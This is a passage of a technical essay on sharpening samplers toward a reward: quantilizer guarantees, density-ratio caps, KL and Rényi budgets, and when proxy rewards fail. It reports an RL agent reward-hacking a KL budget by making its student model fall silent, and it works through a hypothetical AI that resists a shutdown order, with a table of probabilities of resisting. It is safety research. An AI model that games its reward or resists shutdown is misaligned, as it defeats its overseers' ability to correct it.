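| Bit strings | *QGFN* | 1 to 2.7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Processor schedules | Zhang and colleagues | speedup up to 4, with R = e^speedup | 200 | over 10^34 |
| RNA, peptides and proteins | Jiralerspong and colleagues | standardized, with R = e^score | 4 to 256 tried | 55 to 10^111 for a score one standard deviation lower |

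The three fragment tasks all use predicted binding to the same protein. Their exponents can be roughly compared despite the different scales, because constant factors cancel. The exponents range from 4 to 32, so the field has no standard value even for one of its most familiar problems.

### What a high exponent costs

The most immediate drawback of a high exponent is unstable training. A common GFlowNet loss squares the difference between the network's log-probabilities and a target that contains β log R. At β = 256, two sequences whose standardized scores differ by 2 have targets 512 apart, so early mistakes can cause very large corrections. Jiralerspong and colleagues capped the size of each correction to stabilize training at high exponents. Zhang and colleagues found that the best schedules from a network trained only at a temperature of 0.01 (β = 100) were slower than those from one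 trained only at 0.03 (β of about 33). Training across temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and then sampling at 0.01 worked better than either.

Raising the exponent too far also reduces diversity. *QGFN* compares standard GFlowNets trained at a series of exponents, using 1,000 molecules drawn from each. Mean reward rose with β. Average similarity at first fell, so moderate sharpening did not make the molecules more alike, but beyond a certain point the number of distinct high-scoring molecules dropped sharply. This drop is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a sampler concentrates on one or a few kinds of output when many are equally good.

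An exact tilted distribution would keep equally good outputs in their original proportions at any exponent, so mode collapse is a failure of training. A GFlowNet usually learns from objects it generates. If it settles early on a few high-scoring molecules, it rarely generates others that are just as good and has little chance to learn from them. The *QGFN* samplers get some of their greediness from a second network, which let them reach high rewards at lower exponents and avoid much of this collapse. But training took 6 hours 20 minutes instead of 3 hours 25 minutes.

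These drawbacks still limit the exponents researchers choose. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) compares several values of the exponent β on RNA-binding tasks. β = 20 gave the highest average reward, but training at that value was unstable on the hardest task, and β = 10 gave the best overall results. Where training difficulty limits β, better training methods will let researchers raise it.

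## How much protection is left at a given exponent

A reward-proportional sampler can still produce a harmful output, so its safety depends on how often it does. One way to measure the protection is by the largest density ratio, t, which is the greatest factor by which the sampler raises any output's probability over the base distribution. If the base produces a harmful output once in a million draws and t is 10, the sampler produces it at most ten times in a million, however high its reward.

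### The quantilizer's guarantee

Suppose each output x has a cost c(x), which is zero if the output is harmless and positive if it does damage. The costs need not appear anywhere in the reward. The sampler's average cost is

Σ p(x) · c(x) = Σ p₀(x) · [p(x)/p₀(x)] · c(x) ≤ t · Σ p₀(x) · c(x)

because the ratio in brackets never exceeds t. The last sum is the base distribution's average cost, so the sampler's average cost is at most t times the base's. A quantilizer has t = 1/q, so its average cost is at most 1/q times the base's.

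Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers with this bound in mind. According to MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent of actions does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base, and one that samples from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, only that the base rarely takes them.

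The same reasoning applies to indirect harm. A system told only to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job, since a maximizer would certainly do well enough. But if people almost never delegate tasks this way and the base distribution imitates people, a quantilizer will almost never do it either.

If a sampler can raise each output's probability by a factor of at most t, it can't earn a higher average reward than a quantilizer, which gives the full factor to the highest-scoring outputs until the total probability reaches one. A sampler's largest density ratio also determines the lowest average cost it can guarantee, because, as the essay *when to use quantilization* explains, all the cost might lie on the output whose probability has grown the most.

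The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose half of the base's outputs have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,002. The base loses 1 on average, because the two nearly cancel. A sampler with a cap of 2 could draw entirely from the harmful half and lose 1,002. According to the essay, if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the only safe policy is to imitate the base exactly.

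### The cap for a tilted sampler

A tilted distribution has a largest density ratio too. Dividing p₀(x) · R(x)^β / Z by p₀(x) leaves R(x)^β / Z, and Z is the average of R^β under the base. The ratio is greatest for the output with the highest reward, so

t = Rmax^β / E[R^β]

where E is the average over the base distribution. At β = 0 the cap is 1, because the sampler is then the base itself.

In the earlier molecule example, the base was uniform over a million molecules that scored 0.9 and twelve that scored 1.0. Suppose one of the twelve is harmful in a way the score doesn't reflect. The base produces it about once in a million draws.

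| β | Largest density ratio | Probability of drawing the harmful molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.00011% |
| 32 | 29 | 0.0029% |
| 64 | 840 | 0.084% |
| 96 | 19,000 | 1.9% |
| 128 | 75,000 | 7.5% |
| Limit | 83,000 | 8.3% |

At β = 32, the sampler keeps most of its protection. Raising β from 32 to 96 increases the average reward only from 0.900 to 0.923, but makes the harmful molecule about 650 times as likely. As β goes to infinity, the sampler approaches drawing each of the twelve best molecules equally often. A maximizer that always returned the same one of the twelve would have a density ratio of about a million, and would return the harmful molecule either every time or never.

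A designer can also choose β based on a tolerable risk. If the harmful molecule should appear at most once in a thousand draws, the cap must stay below 1,000, so β can be no higher than about 65.

Since the slope of log Z in β is m, the average log-reward, the logarithm of the cap rises at the rate

d(log t)/dβ = log Rmax − m

The cap therefore rises fastest while typical outputs are still far below the best, and levels off as they get close to it. In the molecule example, the cap doubles about every 6.6 units of β until the twelve best molecules make up a noticeable share of the draws. Most of the protection is gone by the time the average reward improves much.

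Sharpening makes a harmful output rarer than in the base if its reward is low enough for the density ratio, R(x)^β / E[R^β], to fall below 1. If the harmful molecule scored 0.9 instead of 1.0, it would be slightly rarer at β = 96 than in the base, and its probability would approach zero as β increased further. Sharpening therefore helps against harms that the reward detects, but it makes undetected harms near the top of the ranking more likely.

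### Estimating the cap from samples

Nobody can list every output of a real system, so a developer would have to estimate the cap from samples. In the molecule example, a batch of 10,000 draws from the base has an 89 percent chance of containing none of the twelve best. Every molecule in a batch without them scores 0.9. If the developer then took 0.9 as the highest possible reward, the estimated cap would be 1 at every exponent, and sharpening would look harmless.

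The mistake is less dangerous when the developer knows the true maximum, because it would then make them too cautious. With Rmax set to 1.0, the same batch gives an estimated cap of about 719,000 at β = 128, compared with a true cap of 75,000. Missing the rare high scorers makes the estimate of E[R^β] too small, and therefore the estimated cap too large.

The formula also applies only to the exact distribution, and a trained network may be more concentrated. One participant in the discussion *explained simply quantilizers* notes that the reward-maximizing algorithm PPO has trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A network that collapses onto one of the twelve molecules has a far higher density ratio than the formula gives for its exponent.

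### One family of penalties

For the same cap, a quantilizer gets more reward than a tilted sampler, though sometimes only a little. In the earlier example with base probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 percent for A, B and C, tilting at β = 10 made A about 24 times as likely, for an average reward of 9.15. A quantilizer with the same cap would draw A 24 percent of the time and B the other 76 percent, for an average of 9.24. But its KL divergence from the base would be larger, 2.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms) instead of 2.24. A quantilizer gets the highest average reward possible for a given cap, while a tilted sampler gets the highest possible for a given KL divergence.

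Taylor showed that the two measures belong to one family, the *Rényi divergences*. The divergence of order α is

D_α(p ‖ p₀) = log(average of (p/p₀)^(α−1) under p) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, which is an average of log-ratios. As α grows, the largest ratios get more weight, and at infinity the divergence is log t, where t is the largest ratio.

Suppose a sampler maximizes its average log-reward minus λ times this divergence. At order 1, the solution is the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ. At order infinity, the penalty depends only on t, and the best sampler for any given t is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. The overall solution is therefore a quantilizer whose q depends on λ, the rewards and the base.

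In between, setting the derivative to zero gives a density ratio proportional to

(log R(x) − c)^(1/(α−1))

for outputs whose log-reward exceeds a threshold c, and zero for the rest. At order 2, the ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold. At higher orders the line bends over until it is flat, which is the quantilizer. At orders close to 1 the threshold falls away and the ratio grows exponentially with the log-reward, so an output with an extraordinary reward can rise almost without restraint.

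### Why a KL budget is weaker

The KL divergence, which developers of language models usually penalize or limit to a fixed budget, charges very little for a huge increase in the probability of a rare event, because it averages the logarithms of the ratios. If an event has a tiny base probability ε, the smallest KL divergence that raises its probability to p is approximately

p · log(1/ε) + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

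For a one-in-a-billion event, log(1/ε) is 20.7, so raising its probability to one half takes about 9.7 nats. With 20 nats, a sampler could do the same for an event with a base probability of about one in a billion billion.

Higher orders of Rényi divergence give much stronger protection for the same budget of 10 nats.

| What the budget limits | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-billion event |
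|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 52% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.47% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio (order infinity) | 0.0022% |

The last row is the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. In the first row, the ratio can exceed 500 million to 1.

An ordinary tilted sampler can reach that extreme. If one output in a billion has a reward of 2 and all the others have a reward of 1, then setting β = 30 multiplies the odds of drawing the rare one by 2^30, slightly more than a billion. The sampler then draws it 52 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. An exponent of 30 is within the range researchers use for molecules, although such a gap in reward is unusual.

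In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested KL budgets on a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with an unmodified Mixtral base model playing the student. Another model rated how positive the student's replies were, and that rating was the agent's reward. The same base model was the reference for the KL divergence, and the researchers set a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

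The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a silent exchange took so few tokens that many such rewards fitted into one conversation. Starting the silence used many nats, because the base model assigned it a low probability. After several empty turns, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget to become silent and succeeded only part of the time.

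Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of cases and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent. The budgets did not prevent either agent from becoming a worse teacher. Condescending silence is a mild failure, but a dangerous behaviour that is unlikely to start and likely to continue once started would count against the budget in the same way.

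KL divergence does offer one protection. It becomes infinite if an output with zero probability under the base gains any, so a limit on the divergence keeps such outputs at zero. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is worse. It lets the agent move probability straight to the reward-maximizing actions, even if the base gives them none.

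### The base has to be safe

All these guarantees are relative to the base. If 20 percent of the base's outputs are harmful, a cap of 10 allows 200 percent, which is no restriction. MIRI notes that the value of quantilizing depends heavily on how designers specify the base distribution. The usual suggestion is to train a model to imitate people, on the assumption that people rarely do the catastrophic things designers worry about.

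A safe base can also be useless. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves a quantilizer almost no alternatives to choose from. An imitator might also lack a skill that the person has. If it fills in Sudoku grids in a humanlike way but solves only one in a million, a sampler needs a density ratio of about a million to solve them reliably. At that ratio, a harmful action with a one-in-a-million base probability could become a certainty.

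The more basic difficulty is that the designers trust the human demonstrators, but the cap is relative to a model of them. Suppose no demonstrator would ever take some action, but the model, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of one in a million. A sampler that raises this to one in a thousand stays within a cap of 1,000 relative to the model, even though its density ratio relative to the demonstrators is infinite.

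Cohen and colleagues argue that this kind of error is unavoidable for an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable theory of how the demonstrator behaves and gives shorter theories more prior weight. For any theory that fits the data, one can write a second theory that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, and after that event predicts actions that maximize the agent's reward. The existing data can't distinguish the two theories. If the second theory takes 30 more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2^−30, or about a billionth, of the first one's weight.

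Once a new event occurs, the imitator gives reward-maximizing behaviour a small but definite probability, even if the real demonstrator would never behave that way. If that probability is one in a billion, an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise it to about a half, while a quantilizer that can multiply probabilities by at most 22,000 could raise it only to 0.002 percent. More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

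No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment with the silent teacher supports only part of the argument. It shows an agent steering its base model into a simple pattern that real teachers would seldom produce. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the base model's training conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in such circumstances. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than its budget of 10 nats suggests.

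As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible theory assigns to it, and the rest of the time, it asks a person for help. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, this imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, so a cap relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to the demonstrator. But the method requires an intractable calculation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

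### GFlowNets and a plain count of objects

A standard GFlowNet has no explicit base distribution, so its base is effectively uniform over the objects it can build. Nobody has checked that a random object is safe. If a tenth of the molecules that a set of fragments can form are toxic, and toxicity is unrelated to the score, a tenth of the sampler's output will be toxic even at β = 1.

The density ratio is also much less informative here. Suppose a chemist adds a billion molecules with zero reward to the example. The sampler never draws them, so its output at β = 1 is unchanged, and the harmful molecule still appears about 1.1 times in a million. But its probability under a uniform choice is now about one in a billion, so the largest density ratio rises from 1.1 to about 1,100. For a GFlowNet, the probability of harm is therefore a better measure than the ratio.

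Counting also gives extra weight to anything that comes in many versions. A participant in *explained simply quantilizers* asks whether a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action and so fill the list of options with it. Another replies that the options come from a learned model of what a trusted source would do, not from the system that picks among them. That answer works for a base that imitates people, because if people rarely take an action, all its variations together are still rare.

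The protection doesn't hold when every version of a molecule counts equally. If the harmful molecule came in a thousand versions that all scored 1.0, together they would make up 99 percent of the output in the limit of large β, up from 8.3 percent for a single version. Even at β = 1, they would together be about a thousand times as common as a single version.

### When the rewards differ enormously

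The cap rose slowly because the molecule scores were close together. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about AI safety, raised the opposite case in an online discussion of systems that search for the highest-scoring plan. Another participant had argued that useful AI would use something more like *softmax*, the exponential form of the tilted distribution, than argmax. Wei Dai asked which of the standard arguments about AI risk this would change.

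His example was a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function that receives an order to shut down. It might estimate that continuing to run has vastly greater expected utility than shutting down. Softmax would then choose to continue with probability close to 1, as argmax would.

An exponent of 1 does not guarantee mild behaviour. If continuing has a million times the reward of shutting down and the base distribution gives both options equal probability, a sampler at β = 1 shuts down about once in a million decisions. In the exponential form with λ = 1, a score gap of only 14 has about the same effect.

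A base that rarely resists shutdown helps at first. Suppose it resists only once in a billion times and, as before, resisting earns a million times the reward of complying.

| Sampler | Probability of resisting shutdown |
|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.0000001% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 0.00001% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.1% |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 99.9% |

The quantilizer's figure would be the same if resisting had a trillion times the reward, because it uses only the ranking of actions by reward. The tilted sampler uses the size of the reward gap, so raising the exponent from 1 to 2 can take it from nearly always complying to nearly always resisting.

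The participant who replied to Wei Dai did not dispute his arithmetic, but said that his example assumes a flawed utility function and therefore assumes that the designers have already failed. The participant disputed a narrower claim, that searching for the highest-scoring plan magnifies any slight error in the utility function into a disaster. The participant argued that uncertainty compounds as a plan reaches further into the future, so estimates of distant value are very noisy, and a system that takes the highest estimate mostly selects noise. A sensible planner would instead tend to seek *empowerment*, the ability to influence later events, almost regardless of its final goals. Small errors in those goals would then have little effect instead of growing.

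*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* similarly argues that a safe AI could simply empower people without learning their values in detail, because instrumental goals converge on empowerment. It concedes that this convergence would also make altruistic and selfish systems hard to tell apart by what they say and do.

Wei Dai answered that he still didn't see why the case against argmax would not apply equally to softmax. His objection seems stronger than the reply. Noisy estimates may reduce the gap between two distant plans. But a system that seeks empowerment for itself has an obvious reason to avoid being switched off, so the gap in his example could remain very large.

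Bounding the reward offers more reliable protection. If every reward lies between a floor and a ceiling, then

t ≤ (ceiling/floor)^β

This protection is also sensitive to the exponent. For the bit strings in *QGFN*, the bound is about 20 at β = 3 but would be about 79 trillion at β = 32.

### Repeated draws use up the margin

The figures so far are for a single draw, but systems in use make many. In the molecule example, the base has a 1 percent chance of producing the harmful molecule at least once in 10,000 draws. At β = 32, this chance rises to 25 percent. At β = 96, it reaches 50 percent after 36 draws. If the draws are independent and their costs add up, the average total cost is still at most t times the base's average total over the same number of draws, but the base's total grows with every draw.

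Choosing the best of N draws raises the cap. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-N sampling from the base therefore has a density ratio of at most N, which makes it a simple approximation to a quantilizer. Best-of-N sampling from an already sharpened sampler multiplies that sampler's cap by N. Someone who draws 1,000 molecules at β = 32 and keeps the best one gets the harmful molecule 2.5 percent of the time, more often than in a single draw at β = 96, even though the sampler's recorded exponent would still be 32.

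Picking the single most probable output removes all of the protection. In the molecule example, each of the twelve best molecules is more probable than any molecule outside the twelve at any exponent above zero. A system trained at β = 1 that always returned its most probable molecule would therefore be a maximizer.

The margin shrinks fastest when a harm needs several steps. Suppose a dangerous plan takes five actions, each with a 1 percent chance under the base. The base completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that samples each action from the top 10 percent can raise each chance to 10 percent, and would then complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. That is an increase by a factor of 10^5, compared with 10 for a single action. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and *explained simply quantilizers* gives the example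 of a system that trades stocks every day, where correlations between days can multiply the harm.

Designers can avoid this multiplication by applying one cap to the whole plan. A cap of 10 on the five-step sequence would keep its probability to at most one in a billion. A tilted sampler also has a single cap per plan if its reward scores the complete plan, but one that sharpens each action separately has a new cap at every step.

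Cohen and colleagues recommend the same approach for KL divergence, which developers often penalize token by token. When they made the conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, the budget per token fell, so the agent would have appeared closer to the base model on a per-token measure. But its silent turns stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because the switch used up part of the budget only once and the agent had more of the conversation left in which to use it.

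## When the reward is wrong: the point where sharpening stops helping

A cap on the density ratio limits how much harm a sharpened sampler can do, but leaves open whether a further increase in β makes the typical output better or worse. The average log-reward can't fall as β rises, because it is what the exponent acts on. The true value v has no such guarantee. Multiplying the earlier formula for dp/dβ by v(x) and summing over all outputs gives

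d(average v)/dβ = covariance of v and log R

where the covariance is over the outputs that the sampler currently draws. True value rises as long as higher-scoring draws tend to be better ones, and falls once they tend to be worse. The sign can change as β increases, because the sampler then compares outputs nearer the top of the ranking. A docking score that reliably separates useless molecules from decent ones may fail to separate decent ones from the best.

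### Gaussian errors: a constant share of each gain is real

Suppose an output's log-reward is its true value plus an error, log R = v + e, and that under the base the two follow independent normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero. Then R^β = exp(βv) · exp(βe), so sharpening tilts the value and the error separately. Tilting a normal distribution in this way leaves its spread unchanged and moves its mean by β times its variance:

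average v = βσ_v² and average e = βσ_e²

The fraction of each gain in the score that reflects a gain in true value is therefore σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_e²), where σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. This fraction is one half if the two standard deviations are equal, and one tenth if σ_e is three times σ_v. It doesn't depend on the exponent, so true value keeps rising as sharpening raises the score.

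At a given β, error in the score doesn't change the average true value, but it increases the KL divergence from the base, which is β²(σ_v² + σ_e²)/2. With σ_v = 1 and σ_e = 3, raising the average true value by 2 takes 20 nats, compared with 2 nats for a perfect score. With a fixed KL budget, a noisy score therefore still gives some improvement, but less than a perfect one. In a finite set of outputs, the gains end when the sampler picks only the top scorer, which is usually a good output. If value and error have equal spreads, the top scorer among a million outputs has a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on average.

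The separation requires the error to be independent of the value and the average of exp(βe) to be finite, but the error need not be normally distributed. The average is finite at every β if large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with such light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true value.

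### Heavy-tailed errors: back to the base level

The outcome changes if extreme errors are more common. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average of exp(βe) is then infinite for every β > 0, so no tilted distribution exists, and the KL penalty fails badly.

Errors above a million have a base probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to 1 percent uses only 0.22 nats of KL divergence and gains at least 10,000 in average score. Because the errors are independent of the values, its outputs are no better than the base model's. Targeting rarer errors raises the score more and uses less KL. Putting 0.1 percent of the probability on errors above a trillion takes 0.05 nats and adds at least a billion to the average score. However strict the KL limit, some policy within it has an enormous score and no extra true value. Kwa and colleagues call this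 catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it.

In a finite set of outputs, the tilted distribution does exist, and average true value rises slightly before falling back. Among a million outputs, the largest error would typically be around 1,000. At β of about 0.014, the output with that error makes up half of the draws, and average true value has risen by only about 0.007 standard deviations. By β = 0.03, the sampler draws that output almost every time. Its true value is a random draw from the base distribution, so on average the gain has disappeared.

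In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used a search method to measure the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warned that later sources of reward might differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. A score with a ceiling can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but a few large errors just below the ceiling can do similar damage.

### A few overrated outputs

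In the molecule example, suppose the twelve molecules that score 1.0 are worthless and the million that score 0.9 are worth 0.9. The errors are no longer independent of the score, because they all occur at the highest score. The last column of the table adds 10,000 molecules that score 0.95 and are worth 0.95.

| β | Average score, original set | True value, original set | True value, with 10,000 good molecules added |
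|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| 96 | 0.923 | 0.694 | 0.843 |
| 108 | 0.951 | 0.439 | 0.759 |
| 128 | 0.990 | 0.093 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 1.000 | below 0.001 | 0.027 |

In the original set, true value falls as soon as β increases, though at first too slowly to notice. With the extra molecules, it rises until β is about 59, where the twelve worthless molecules make up about one draw in 200, and then falls. The best exponent raises true value by only 0.005 over the base, while β = 200 eliminates nearly all of it.

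Concentrating on the twelve would beat the original 0.9 only if at least eleven of them were actually worth 1.0. When the scores near the top are close together, sharpening can gain little, so even a low error rate can outweigh the gain.

### One turning point, or several

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its base model. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), they found that optimizing the true reward gave gains roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, whereas optimizing a learned proxy could eventually make the output worse.

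Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem about the shape of the curve. It concerns any family of samplers with one strength parameter θ, such as β for a tilted sampler or n for best-of-n sampling, and it has three conditions:

- Raising θ increases the odds of any higher-scoring output over any lower-scoring one.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with θ is higher for higher scores.
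- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

Under these conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Tilted samplers meet the first two conditions because the odds grow as (R₁/R₂)^β and the log-probability changes at the rate log R − m.

As sharpening increases, average true reward can follow four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking and its peak the hacking threshold. If true reward varies smoothly with the score, its slopes at the bottom and top of the score scale determine the pattern. Hacking occurs when higher scores mean better outputs at the bottom of the scale and worse outputs at the top.

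The theorem is too broad as stated. Consider four groups of outputs:

| Number of outputs | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

All three conditions hold, but each group in turn dominates the draws as β increases. The average true value is 0.09 at β = 0, 0.83 at β = 2, 0.17 at β = 4 and 0.91 at β = 6, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

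A narrower version holds for tilted samplers. As β increases, the average true value crosses any given level at most as many times as true value does as the score increases. If true value rises with the score and then falls, it crosses each level at most twice, so the average has at most one turning point. This covers the most common worry, that the score is informative up to some point and misleading beyond it.

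In the first of two tests of this pattern, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, write 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a second model's scores as the proxy reward. They set the true score equal to the proxy except in a top slice of responses, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. With best-of-n sampling, the average true score rose and then fell as n grew. When the slice was the top 5 percent, a softer selection rule did about 10 percent better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. A batch of 50 has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one response from that slice.

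*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β · score). Its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. Another variant in the paper, best-of-Poisson, takes the best of a random number of candidates. If the scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson and a tilted sampler with the same average score have KL divergences from the base distribution that differ by at most 0.007 nats, so results for best-of-Poisson should nearly apply to the tilted sampler.

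In the second test, a large reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller proxies to imitate it, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. For some proxies, the true score rose and then fell as the exponent increased, so the best exponent was at the peak. For proxies whose scores consistently disagreed with the true scores, the best exponent was zero, which leaves the base model unchanged.

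Aminian and colleagues give a bound that shows the two opposing effects of β. They convert scores to percentiles between 0 and 1 and measure *regret*, the shortfall in average true reward compared with the best possible policy. For a tilted sampler,

regret ≤ log(C)/β + √ε · (√C + √Ĉ)

Here 1/C is the base probability of the truly best outputs, 1/Ĉ is the base probability of the outputs ranked highest by the proxy, and ε is a squared-error measure that weights the largest errors more heavily as β grows. As β increases, the first term falls and the second rises. The bound is often too loose to use for choosing an exponent. If the outputs ranked highest by the proxy have a base probability of 1/83,000, √Ĉ is about 289, so the bound guarantees nothing unless √ε is below about 1/289.

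One experiment supports the general pattern. A small language model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, a reward model chose among up to 256 candidates, and a separate language model judged how harmless the chosen reply was. With a weak reward model, best-of-n became worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. Both effects were small, since harmlessness scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so a better reward model mattered far more than the choice of exponent.

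### Choosing the exponent from a few true scores

A developer who can obtain some true scores can use the covariance formula to set β, raising it until the covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, HedgeTune. The developer collects a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. Reweighting the sample then gives an estimate, for any setting of the sampler, of how a slightly stronger setting would change the average true score. A standard root-finding method locates the setting where this change is zero.

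The calibration happens once and doesn't require the language model's probabilities. The true scores can come from people or from a judge that is too expensive to use routinely. If the curve has several turning points, though, the root might be a minimum, like the one near β = 4 in the four-group example.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends the idea by giving the base model an exponent of its own, so that the sampler draws in proportion to p₀^α · exp(βr). More generally, it combines the scores of several models, each with its own weight. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. The calibration has four steps:

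1. Draw a batch of candidate answers to each calibration question from the base model.
2. Obtain every candidate's true score and its score from each model in the pool.
3. Start all weights at 1 and calculate the average true score of the answers that the weighted sampler would pick.
4. Adjust the weights repeatedly to raise this average, with an optional penalty on large weights.

The penalty is useful because the best weights are sometimes infinite. A weight can also be negative, which helps when a proxy is wrong more often than chance, because its preference is then evidence against an answer. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a model that was right 63.4 percent of the time with artificial proxies of varying accuracy, using 200 questions for calibration. A negative β made use of proxies with accuracy below about 40 percent, roughly the level of random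 guessing. HedgeTune is essentially the special case with α fixed at 1 and β not allowed below zero. With those restrictions, the best β for the worst proxies was zero, which prevented harm but left their evidence unused.

The second test used school mathematics problems and four small language models. One model generated up to 200 answers, and all four scored them. The test again used 200 calibration questions.

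| Model that generated the answers | Plain sampling | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Calibrated sampling | Top calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The last column shows the accuracy of always taking the candidate with the highest calibrated score, which is higher than the accuracy of sampling in every row. Maximizing a score over a limited batch can therefore work better than sampling once the score has been corrected using true answers. However, these results come from small models on tasks where answers are easy to check, and the paper leaves goals such as safety and low toxicity to later work.

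A small calibration sample from the base also misses rare errors. If a chemist measured the true value of 200 random molecules from the example, the chance of including any of the twelve worthless ones would be about 1 in 400. With the 10,000 good molecules added, a typical sample would contain about two of them and none of the twelve. The chemist would then see only evidence that higher scores are better, and would conclude from the calibration that β should be raised without limit.

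### Envelope sampling: labelling what a sharpened sampler would produce

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing which outputs receive true labels. In the molecule example, finding all twelve worthless molecules by labelling molecules at random would take about 3.1 million labels on average. Labelling draws from the sampler at β = 128 would take about 42, because nine in ten of those draws are among the twelve.

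The method draws outputs for labeling from an *envelope distribution*. Fixing the errors that dominate in the sharpened sampler can make others dominate, so the labels should cover every sampler that might result from the correction. To build the envelope, the researchers assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current score. For each output, they find the highest probability that any reward within that distance would give it after sharpening, then rescale these values to sum to 1. The envelope resembles the sharpened distribution but gives extra weight to the sharpened sampler's rarer outputs.

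The procedure is as follows:

1. Train or compute a sampler sharpened with the current score.
2. Draw outputs from it and randomly reject some, keeping the less probable ones more often, so that the accepted outputs follow the envelope.
3. Obtain true labels for the accepted outputs and use them to correct the score.
4. Return to the base model and sharpen it with the corrected score.

A theorem explains the choice. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure regret as the shortfall in average true reward minus the KL cost, compared with sharpening on the true reward itself, and show that

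regret ≤ (β/2) · C · variance of the remaining error

The variance is over the distribution that supplies the labels. C is the largest density ratio between any sampler the corrected score might produce and that distribution, and the envelope makes C as small as possible. The bound grows with β, so stronger sharpening needs a more accurate correction. The bound also depends on the assumed distance between the score and the truth, which a developer usually can't check.

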